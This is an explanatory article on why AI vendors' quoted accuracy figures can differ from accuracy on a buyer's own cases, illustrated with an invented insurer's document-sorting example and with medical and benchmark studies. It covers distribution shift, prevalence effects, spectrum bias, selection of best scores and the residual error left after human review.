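# Vendor accuracy claims and accuracy on a buyer's own cases: how large the gap is, and how much human review it calls for

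## What an accuracy figure says, and what a buyer needs to know

Vendors usually quote an accuracy figure for AI products that sort documents, read medical scans, flag suspicious payments or answer customers' questions. "96% accurate" means that 96% of the product's outputs were right in some test. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), which is for public-sector buyers, notes that many vendors rely on technical metrics like this in their fact sheets. It lists 85% to 100% as a good range for accuracy, depending on how complex the task is.

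A buyer needs to distinguish the *vendor figure* from *deployment accuracy*. The vendor figure is the accuracy a seller reports in its sales material, based on data and conditions the seller chose. Deployment accuracy is the share of outputs that are right on the buyer's own cases in ordinary use.

In an invented example, an insurer receives 100,000 documents a year and wants software to sort them. A vendor offers a tool that it says is 96% accurate, based on a test of 500 documents. The tool correctly sorted 441 of the 450 standard documents and 39 of the 50 hard ones, for a total of 480. Of the documents the insurer receives, 60% are standard, 30% are hard, and 10% are of a type that the vendor's test did not include. After staff checks, the insurer will accept at most 2% of documents in the wrong place, or 2,000 a year.

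*Case mix* means the proportions in which different types of case occur. The vendor's was 90% standard and 10% hard, which differs from the insurer's. The type missing from the test is an *edge case*, one that is rare in the test data or absent from it but occurs in use. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data in the test and the data in use, which for the insurer includes both the changed proportions and the new type. Even if the tool were 96% accurate on the insurer's documents, it would misfile 4,000 a year, twice as many as the insurer will accept. A tool at the bottom of the coalition's good range would misfile 15,000.

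### Four things behind the number

An accuracy figure such as "96% accurate" depends on the system, the test cases, the way the testers count results and the *reference standard*, which is the judgement or record they treat as the right answer.

An accuracy figure depends on the software around a model as well as on the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, which a model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the task and manages what it can carry over from one step to the next. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scores 62.7% in the standard harness, where it keeps whatever notes it chooses, and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to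 TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% for Sol that came from the standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same.

Office paperwork is very different from puzzle games, and on a sorting task, a change of set-up may barely affect overall accuracy but still change how individual cases are labelled. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight plausible set-ups, which varied, for example, in whether the instructions included worked examples. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. When she ran one set-up five times unchanged, 5.42% of the questions still changed label at least once. A buyer whose settings differ from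 the vendor's may therefore get the same overall accuracy but different errors.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example of how the mix of cases affects measured accuracy. A system that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is right on 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In the proportions in which Germans keep the two animals, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured the same system correctly, and their results differ only because the mix of animals does. The insurer has read a figure like the first tester's, but a much larger share of its own cases are of the kind the system more often gets wrong.

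*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two measures that tend to be confused when accuracy is given as a single percentage. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of questions like them. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that wider set. Even generalized accuracy isn't enough for the insurer, since a tenth of its documents may be unlike anything in the vendor's 500. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on another NIST document, call accuracy necessary but insufficient and cite a growing body of field reports in which AI agents did well on benchmarks and less well in deployment. They describe their own tests of 14 models as preliminary. A buyer wants *external validation*, which is a test on data from a place or time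 that played no part in building the system, and preferably *local validation*, which is external validation on the buyer's own cases.

An accuracy figure also depends on which cases are counted and in what unit. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the accuracy of her main set-up rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. A vendor who leaves out the documents that a tool marked "unsure" is doing much the same. If a tool reads ten fields from each form and gets 99% of the fields right, only about 90% of the forms will be entirely right, assuming that the errors fall independently. Both percentages are correct, but an insurer that pays claims from whole forms needs the lower one.

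In Yorke's study, accuracy means agreement with the topics that human coders had assigned. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed with one another and disagreed with the coders. Each of these counted as a model error, although we cannot tell from the count alone who was mistaken on which question. The insurer therefore needs to know whose filing rules determined the correct answers for the vendor's 500 documents. If the vendor's testers filed a disputed invoice under invoices but the insurer files it under complaints, the tool can be marked correct in the test for a choice that the insurer would consider a mistake.

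### The basic measures

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app claimed to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population without finding a single case.

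Other measures separate the types of error, and all but one of those below are calculated from a table of four counts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses real data on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The 894 women in the data came from a later period than the women whose data the developers used to build the model. ADNEX flags a woman as high risk if the estimated probability is 10% or more.

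| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

*Prevalence* is the share of cases in which the target condition is present, here 434 of 894, or 49%. *Sensitivity* is the share of those cases that the system flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of the remaining cases that it leaves unflagged, 296 of 460, or 64%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of the system's alerts that are right, 414 of 578, or 72%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right, 710 of 894, or 79%. A buyer can't tell from that figure alone that the model misses few cancers and raises many false alarms.

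Sensitivity and positive predictive value have the same numerator, and people often confuse them. Sensitivity starts from the women who have cancer, whom nobody can identify on the day. Positive predictive value starts from the women with an alert, which is all the doctor has to go on. It also moves with prevalence, as the formula in Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, makes plain:

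positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a clinic used ADNEX on 1,000 women, only 50 of whom had a malignant tumour, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The model would flag about 48 of the 50 and about 339 of the other 950. About 12% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 72% before. Its accuracy would be 66%, while a rule that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.

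The prevalence in a test often reflects only how the test was put together. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* stresses that in many studies the researchers set it themselves by choosing how many sick and healthy people to recruit, partly on the basis of budget and convenience. A vendor's positive predictive value is therefore specific to the vendor's test set. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better to other populations. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes but concede that features of the population can shift them too. A buyer with harder cases than the vendor's should expect such a shift.

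*AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that the system gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking; ADNEX reached 0.91. Because AUC measures only ranking, it does not show how many errors a system makes once someone has set the score that triggers an alert. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even the women at highest risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation. They add that there is no AUC value above which a model becomes useful.

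A sorting tool has many categories instead of two, but the same measures apply to each. Sensitivity for complaints, for example, is the share of complaints that reach the complaints team, which matters if the insurer must answer formal complaints by a legal deadline. The GovAI Coalition suggests asking vendors whether their system leans towards false positives or false negatives, which an overall accuracy of 96% does not show.

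### The buyer's two questions

The insurer needs to know how often the tool is wrong on its own documents, and how many of those errors will remain after people have checked. The *error rate before review*, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong when they leave the system, which is 1 minus deployment accuracy. What remains depends on two further quantities. The *share of errors sent to review*, s, is the share of all wrong outputs that fall among those a person checks. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of the wrong outputs in front of reviewers that they notice and correct. The *residual error*, r, is the share of outputs still wrong after review:

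r = e × (1 − s × c)

Review removes an error only if the error reaches a reviewer and the reviewer catches it, so the share of errors removed is s × c. The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce by changing correct outputs. The insurer needs r to be 2% or less.

The value of s can differ from the share of documents that staff review. If staff pick documents at random, the two are equal on average, so a fifth of the documents will contain about a fifth of the errors. If staff check the documents on which the tool reports low confidence, s can be much higher than the share they read, or lower if the tool tends to be confidently wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses separate symbols for the review budget and the share of errors that falls within it. Even the workload can be hard to predict from a review rule. When Yorke applied the rule "send every output scoring below 0.99 to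 a person" to all eight set-ups, it flagged anything from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs. The score was a probability taken from the model's output, with no guarantee that it matched the chance of being right. No reviewers took part, so the study could not measure what they would have caught.

The catch rate needs its own number for the same reason. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments, assumes that the AI has an 80% chance of flagging a detectable error and that the reviewer has a separate 80% chance of correcting it. Both figures are inputs to the simulation, not findings about real reviewers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also allows that a field on a form may still be wrong after a person has checked it. A buyer who assumes that checking a document makes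 it correct has implicitly set c to 1.

### What a demonstration can show

Many buyers see a product work before they see any test results. The salesperson feeds in a document, and the tool files it correctly. With 95% confidence, one correct run rules out only error rates above 95%, because a tool that gets nineteen documents in twenty wrong still has a 5% chance of getting a single document right.

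Twenty correct runs in a row are stronger evidence, but not by as much as most people expect. With 95% confidence, they rule out only error rates above about 14%. If the error rate is e, the chance of twenty correct answers on random cases is (1 − e)²⁰, which equals 5% when e is about 14%. A tool that was wrong on one document in ten would still get all twenty right about one time in eight. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* discusses the same calculation for small medical trials in which no patient came to harm, and allows for other confidence levels.

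For more than about 30 cases, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the error rate, which is 3/n after n runs with no errors. Ruling out an error rate above 2% therefore takes about 150 runs without an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for assessing the safety of treatments, warns against reading "no events" as "no problem" and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked. In a sales meeting, people often judge the output by whether it looks right, and nobody has checked it against a reference standard.

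All these limits apply only if the cases are a random sample of the buyer's own. Twenty random documents from the insurer's post would include, on average, two of the type that the vendor never tested. Twenty documents supplied by the vendor might include none, so the tool could misfile all 10,000 documents of that type each year and still make no errors in the demonstration.

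## Theory: why a chosen test set overstates accuracy

An overall accuracy figure is an average over different types of case. To calculate it, multiply the share of cases in each type by the accuracy on that type, then add up the results:

accuracy = sum over all types of (share of the type × accuracy on the type)

In the vendor's test, 90% of the documents were standard and 10% were hard. The tool correctly sorted 98% of the standard documents and 78% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy was 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.78 = 0.882 + 0.078 = 0.96, which is the vendor's figure.

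A buyer's accuracy is a sum of the same form, so it can differ from the vendor's in only three ways. The types may occur in different proportions, the system may do better or worse on the buyer's cases of a given type, or the buyer may have cases of a type that the test left out.

For the insurer, standard documents contribute 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588 and hard ones 0.30 × 0.78 = 0.234, for a total of 0.822. The remaining tenth of its documents adds between 0, if the tool gets them all wrong, and 0.10, if it gets them all right. From the vendor's data, the insurer can therefore conclude only that the accuracy is between 82.2% and 92.2%. Even at 92.2%, the tool would misfile 7,800 documents a year, almost four times what the insurer will accept.

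Suppose that accuracy on the missing type is 55%.

| Type of document | Number a year | Accuracy | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60,000 | 98% | 1,200 |
| Hard | 30,000 | 78% | 6,600 |
| Missing from the vendor's test | 10,000 | 55% | 4,500 |
| All | 100,000 | 87.7% | 12,300 |

The vendor figure implied 4,000 errors. Without the missing type, the other 90,000 documents are two-thirds standard and one-third hard, and the tool sorts 91.3% of them correctly. The changed proportions therefore account for 4.7 points of the 8.3-point gap, and the missing type accounts for the other 3.6. (The split would differ slightly if we made the changes in another order.) None of the gap comes from lower accuracy within a type, because we assume that the insurer's hard documents are no harder than the vendor's. If they were fainter scans and the tool sorted only 70% of them correctly, overall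 accuracy would fall by a further 2.4 points.

The range of 82.2% to 92.2% also depends on the 98% and the 78% being exact. The 78% comes from only 50 documents, so with 95% confidence the true value could be from about 65% to 87%. Hard documents make up nearly a third of the insurer's post, compared with a tenth of the vendor's test, so this uncertainty alone could move the insurer's total by three or four points.

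### Why reweighting cannot supply a missing type

If only the proportions differ, the buyer can correct the vendor's figure by reweighting the test results. Each type's weight is its share of the buyer's cases divided by its share of the test. A standard document gets a weight of 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, and a hard one gets 0.30/0.10, or 3. The missing type can't be given a weight, because 0.10/0 is undefined. A buyer who overlooks this type gets 91.3%, which is the accuracy on the other nine-tenths of the post. If they apply that figure to all of the post, they will expect about 8,700 errors and get 12,300.

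Statisticians call this a failure of overlap, and it comes up wherever people apply results from one population to another. *DOLCE* (2025), which covers evaluating a new decision rule from an old rule's records, points out that those records contain no information about situations the old rule never produced. The usual remedies, such as dropping the awkward cases or limiting their weight, make the estimate more stable but typically change the population it describes. As with the insurer's range, *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) uses an ordinary estimate where the data overlap and the worst and best possible values where they don't.

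Chen and Xia (2026) show the problem mathematically in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. If some new cases fall where there is no old data, an average over the new cases that depends on what the old data would have shown there can take any value. They avoid this by pairing each new case with similar old ones and assuming that the system's outputs change only gradually between similar inputs. Their method also compares the correct answers within each pair, so someone has to label a sample of the new cases. An insurer with those labels could simply check how often the tool was right on that sample.

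The same limit applies to repairing a system. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained models to predict from US census data whether a person had a job. When the training data covered all ages but over-represented young people, the model was 69% accurate on the general population, and reweighting the data raised this to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, accuracy was 66%. Reweighting could not fix this because there were no older people to give more weight to, so they trained a new model on additional data from all ages, which reached 73%.

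A buyer also needs to know how large the missing share is. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) explains how to estimate it by comparing recorded characteristics, such as age. It warns that the true share may be higher, because two groups can also differ in unrecorded ways. The insurer's 10% counts only the documents that staff recognize as a new type. Some of the documents they call standard may also differ from anything in the vendor's test, perhaps because a broker uses its own template.

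### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Researchers classify distribution shift by what stays the same. Here, the input x is the document and the correct answer y is the right folder.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same correct answer, or the same chance of each answer. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the term to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a system that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the system has learned only from photographs. The insurer has this problem if handwriting is more common in its documents than it was in the vendor's.

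In *label shift*, also called prevalence shift or prior probability shift, the share of cases with each correct answer changes, but cases with the same answer look as they did before. After a storm, the insurer receives far more damage claims, but they look like the damage claims it received before. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains how to correct the system's probabilities with Bayes' theorem if this assumption holds and the new shares are known.

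In *concept shift*, the relation between input and answer changes. The insurer files disputed invoices under complaints, so this is an example if the vendor files them under invoices. A fact missing from the data can also cause concept shift. In another of their census experiments, Cai and colleagues trained a model on people in West Virginia without data on their education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Two people with identical records in the two states could therefore have different chances of being in work. A model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

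These assumptions determine which of the vendor's results a buyer can reuse. Under covariate shift, the buyer can keep the accuracy on each type of input and substitute their own share of each type, provided the types are narrow enough that the cases within each are alike. Under label shift, the buyer can keep the sensitivity for each category. Under concept shift, the buyer cannot safely reuse either. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that a system needs new information, possibly newly labelled examples, to learn about such a change, and reports no known method for estimating the shares of the categories under concept shift.

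The buyer can't always tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* states that, in the setting it studies, covariate shift and label shift are impossible to distinguish from the data alone. Suppose the insurer starts to receive twice as many angry letters. Under label shift, complaints have become more common, and an angry letter is more likely to be a complaint than before. Under covariate shift, that likelihood hasn't changed. The letters look the same in both cases, so somebody has to read a sample or know why the post changed. Methods that estimate accuracy without labelled cases depend on assumptions about the kind of shift.

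### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

The formula for positive predictive value follows from counting. If a share p of N cases has the condition, the system correctly flags sensitivity × p × N cases and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × N. Positive predictive value is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, so N cancels out.

Dividing the correct alerts by the wrong ones instead gives a version that is easier to use:

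correct alerts per wrong alert = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [p / (1 − p)]

The first bracket describes the system, as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the buyer's cases, and the second describes those cases. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the first bracket is 9. If one case in a hundred has the condition, the system then gives eleven wrong alerts for each correct one. Police cameras that check every passing number plate against a list of wanted cars usually work at a prevalence much lower than one in a hundred.

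Huang, Wan and Ou measured the effect on real data in *Prevalence Determines Precision* (September 2026). ("Precision" is another name for positive predictive value.) Their detector searches the prices of S&P 500 futures, contracts on the main American share index, for the jumps that follow official economic news. It flags a time window if the price moves far enough within two minutes. Official calendars show which windows contained an announcement, so the researchers could check every alert. They ran the same detector on three pools of windows.

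| Pool | Windows | Prevalence | Alerts | Correct alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18.3% |

Someone who had tested the detector on the first two pools and averaged the results would have expected 95.5% of its alerts to be correct in the third. The measured value was 18.3%, and the formula predicted 17.7%.

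The detector was bad because the researchers had left a scaling factor out of its threshold, so it fired on about 36% of ordinary windows. This did not show up in the first pool, which contained no ordinary windows. The second pool contained about 36 ordinary windows, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them, but the problem was hard to see among 111 correct alerts. A test set made up almost entirely of true cases therefore provides almost no information about false alarms.

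The formula's prediction was closer than a buyer could expect, because Huang and colleagues used the detector's actual sensitivity in the third pool, about 66%, which a buyer would not have known in advance. With the 90% sensitivity from the first pool, the formula gives about 23%, still much closer to the true figure than 95.5%. The study covers one financial instrument and one kind of detector, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to other products.

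### Clear cases and healthy controls

Sensitivity and specificity can change too, because they are averages over easier and harder cases. In medicine this is called *spectrum bias* or the *spectrum effect*. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978, warning that a test can seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease if the study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They believed that broader studies, and keeping the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis, might have prevented the early optimism about two tests that later disappointed doctors, including the carcinoembryonic antigen test.

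Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how the choice of participants can make a test look more accurate. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and every test has some error, so the people it misclassifies are mostly those near the dividing line. The fewer such people in the study, the better the test looks. A pregnancy test would do well among antenatal clinic patients and the friends who came with them, since nearly all of them are either clearly pregnant or very unlikely to be. It would do less well in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

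Usher-Smith and colleagues also give an invented example. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, the first study's figures imply that 78% of positive results will be correct, and the second's imply 50%. Both calculations use the prevalence among the doctor's own patients, so correcting for prevalence does not make the first study's figures safe to use.

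The size of the effect varies widely in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which comparing known cases with healthy people overestimated accuracy, measured by the diagnostic odds ratio, about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and specificity has a ratio of 16, and a threefold overestimate would make both appear to be about 87%. The article also mentions a much larger difference for scans for ruptured breast implants, where accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients who had symptoms.

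Sometimes the choice of test cases hardly affects measured accuracy. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* combined nine studies of a genetic test, and leaving out the four whose controls were not suspected of having the disease barely changed the results. With only five studies left, though, the sensitivity could have been anywhere from 59% to 92%, so the analysis might have missed a moderate effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, in about a third of which sensitivity or specificity was clearly associated with prevalence.

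The problem also occurs outside hospitals. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines the research behind the checks American police officers use to judge whether a person has taken drugs. In one laboratory study, officers were less accurate at lower doses of every drug tested at more than one dose, but the researchers highlighted the results for three and six times the usual prescription dose. The other two studies included only drivers whom police had already arrested for impaired driving.

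Studies of medical AI often have the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure*, a review of systems that look for one form of heart failure in ECGs, found that several studies compared known cases with controls or used very selective groups, such as military men, and that some excluded a high proportion of patients.

Such exclusions may seem reasonable to the people who make them. Begg and McNeil (1988), writing about new radiology tests, list the omission of uninterpretable results among the sources of bias. If the vendor's testers had thrown out ten of the hard documents as illegible, and the tool had misfiled eight of them, the tool's score would have risen from 96% (480 out of 500) to 97.6% (478 out of 490). The insurer can't throw out illegible post, because it still has to be filed.

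In the sum over case types, "hard" covers everything from a slightly crooked scan to a page that nobody can read. A vendor can correctly report 78% accuracy on hard documents after testing mostly crooked scans. Splitting the types more finely helps, but each type then contains fewer test documents, so its measured accuracy is less certain.

### Picking the best result

A vendor that tests on representative cases will still tend to overstate accuracy if it tries several versions and reports the best score. Each score is partly luck, because a version may happen to do well on the documents in the test. Choosing the highest score therefore favours versions that were lucky as well as good. Economists and statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

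Suppose a vendor tests ten versions on 500 random documents, and each is truly 95% accurate. Their scores will typically vary by about one percentage point either way. If chance affects each score independently, the best will average about 96.5%, even though that version is no better than the others. This can happen without cheating, and the vendor may sincerely believe that the top-scoring version is an improvement.

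*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this inflates the top scores in public rankings of AI models by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the top two of 173 entries both scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. That is more than the median margin by which new entries took the lead in 2025, which was 0.8 points. Keeping the test private doesn't remove the effect, because it comes from the limited number of questions. The inflation shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the inflation takes four times as many questions.

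The effect is smaller when the versions are similar, because they tend to fail on the same questions and a test that happens to favor one favors most of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and publish only the best. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) report that Meta tested 27 versions before one release. They calculate that 27 versions may need the same correction as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores are correlated. In the example of the ten versions, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the expected inflation from about 1.5 points to about 0.5. A buyer usually doesn't know how many versions were tested or how similar they were.

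Choosing a cut-off score works the same way. If a vendor tries fifty cut-offs on the test set and reports accuracy at the best one, it has partly fitted the cut-off to that set. The remedy for both problems is to choose on one set of cases and measure accuracy on another. When Xu and colleagues chose the leading model on half of a benchmark's questions and scored it on the other half, its score was off by 2.38 points on average before they applied their correction.

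Picking the best test set can be more misleading, because the differences between test sets may be real. A vendor might test its tool at five companies and find accuracies of 96%, 93%, 91%, 90% and 88%. If it advertises the 96%, that figure is true of one company, and testing more documents there would only confirm it. The next customer has more reason to expect about 92%, the average of the five.

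Test cases can also leak into the training data. A system may then recall the answer to a test question instead of working it out. Suppose that 100 of the vendor's 500 documents had been in the training data and the tool sorted all of them correctly. Its total of 480 would then include 380 of the other 400, so its accuracy on new documents would be 95% rather than 96%. In the sum over case types, documents from the training data are a type that appears in the vendor's test set but not among the insurer's documents.

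Leakage can happen without anyone copying a test question. If a random split puts documents from one customer in both the training and test data, the tool may recognise the customer's letterhead. The review of heart-failure systems found a risk of leakage in studies that repeatedly split their data at random without clearly separating training from test data.

### When the gap disappears or reverses

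A buyer's accuracy can match or exceed the vendor's figure. If 97% of the insurer's documents were standard and 3% hard, the same tool would be 97.4% accurate, which is better than the vendor figure. If the tool did equally well on every type of document, the mix would not affect its accuracy. A vendor that fills its test with hard cases will understate the accuracy that most buyers get.

The spectrum effect can also work in the buyer's favour. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed among high-risk patients typically has lower sensitivity but higher specificity in a lower-risk population. Healthy people in the general population are often easier to recognise as healthy than patients already referred to a specialist. A buyer concerned mainly with false alarms on ordinary cases might therefore see a lower rate of them than the vendor reported, but miss more of the true cases.

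Picking the highest score, by contrast, can bias the reported accuracy only upward. The bias is zero if the vendor fixed the version and the threshold before it looked at the test results, and small if the test was large. A buyer has reason to ask how many versions the vendor tested and when it chose this one, though the buyer may have no way to check the answer.

Refitting the system on local data can close the gap or reverse it. If refitting raised the insurer's accuracy to 90% on hard documents and 95% on the type the vendor never tested, the total would be 0.588 + 0.270 + 0.095 = 95.3%, close to the vendor figure. The insurer would still have 4,700 errors a year before review. It would also need to measure its accuracy on documents kept out of the refitting, because otherwise it would repeat the vendor's leakage mistake.

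## Controlled comparisons: the same system on changed data or under changed conditions

The sum over case types explains how accuracy can fall between a vendor's test and a buyer's cases, but not how far it falls in practice. To measure that, researchers can test the same system twice, changing one thing between tests. If nothing else differs, any difference in accuracy beyond chance comes from that change. Researchers have done this by changing the hospital that supplies the data, the software around a model, or the rules for scoring its outputs.

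### A different hospital

A medical model may do worse at a new hospital because the patients there are different, or because its predictions are less reliable there even for familiar kinds of patient. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They used Dutch records of patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter, and predicted who would die within 30 days. They took the five hospitals with the most patients, 10,693 people in all, and left out one hospital at a time. Each time, they built a model on 80% of the patients from the other four hospitals, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the hospital they had left out.

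They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). Four of the five hospitals, when left out, had a different score from the hospitals that had supplied the data. The researchers then gave more weight to the left-out hospital's patients who resembled the original patients, the same correction as giving each of the insurer's hard documents a weight of 3. This shrank or eliminated the gap for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so the gap there came largely from differences in the patients.

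A larger gap remained for Hospital 5. Its death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals, and reweighting raised it only to 2.8%. Patients with similar records may therefore have had a different chance of dying there than at the other hospitals, which would be concept shift. The weights depend only on recorded characteristics, so they can't correct for that. The Brier score also tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, even if a model is no better, so small differences between hospitals are hard to interpret.

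To measure how similar each patient was to the original ones, the researchers used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar records badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual patient. At all five hospitals, the models' predictions got worse as patients became less similar. At Hospital 4, the prediction error rose gradually and then jumped in the least similar tenth of patients. Hospitals 2 and 3 had few dissimilar patients, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could use the model as it is and flag those few. At the other three, they think the model should ideally be adapted.

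Once someone has trained the autoencoder, they can share it without sharing the patients' records. A document vendor could in principle do the same, which would let the insurer pick out unfamiliar documents without seeing other customers' post. Somebody would have to choose the cut-off for "unfamiliar", though, because there is no natural one.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a much larger drop, but several things changed at once. Eniolade trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. On patients held back from the same dataset, all five models had a perfect AUC of 1.00. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23.7% of whom had the disease, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing.

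The models' probabilities were also much less accurate in Boston. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the disease is present. It was at most 0.022 on the Indian test patients, after Eniolade had chosen the best-adjusted version of each model, and between 0.68 and 0.76 in Boston. Eniolade also used conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Coverage, the share of sets that included the right diagnosis, was 80% to 98% on the Indian data and 21% to 25% in Boston. The method is guaranteed to meet its target only if the new cases come from the same population as the cases used to calibrate it.

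These failures are probably related. A model that classified all 97 Boston patients as almost certainly ill would have a calibration error of about 0.76 and coverage of about 24%, and it could not rank the patients. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data, in which most patients were ill. The models failed even though they had creatinine, the blood measurement behind the Boston diagnoses, which suggests that the way the inputs were prepared may have mattered as much as the patients. Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test rather than a formal external validation. A buyer who connects a tool to a database with empty or differently formatted fields could have the same problem, even if the buyer's cases are like the vendor's.

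### Earlier experiments and later findings

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, came closer to changing only the source of the images. They trained a model on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two systems combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The combined figure also overstated how well the model performed within each system, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

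One reason is that a model can score well on the combined images by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, using no other information, gives an AUC of 0.861. The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both. To test whether recognising the hospital affected the diagnosis, they built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. A model trained on data in which pneumonia was about ten times as common in one system as in the other did better than a model trained on balanced data on new images from those two systems, but worse on images from Indiana.

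Newer models still pick up such signals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) covers ten large models that turn tissue images into numerical descriptions, which other software can use for diagnosis. For nine of the ten, the similarity of two images' descriptions depended more on the medical centre the images came from than on the type of cancer. Software built on these descriptions could therefore learn the same shortcut as the pneumonia model, though this doesn't by itself show that diagnoses will be wrong at a new centre.

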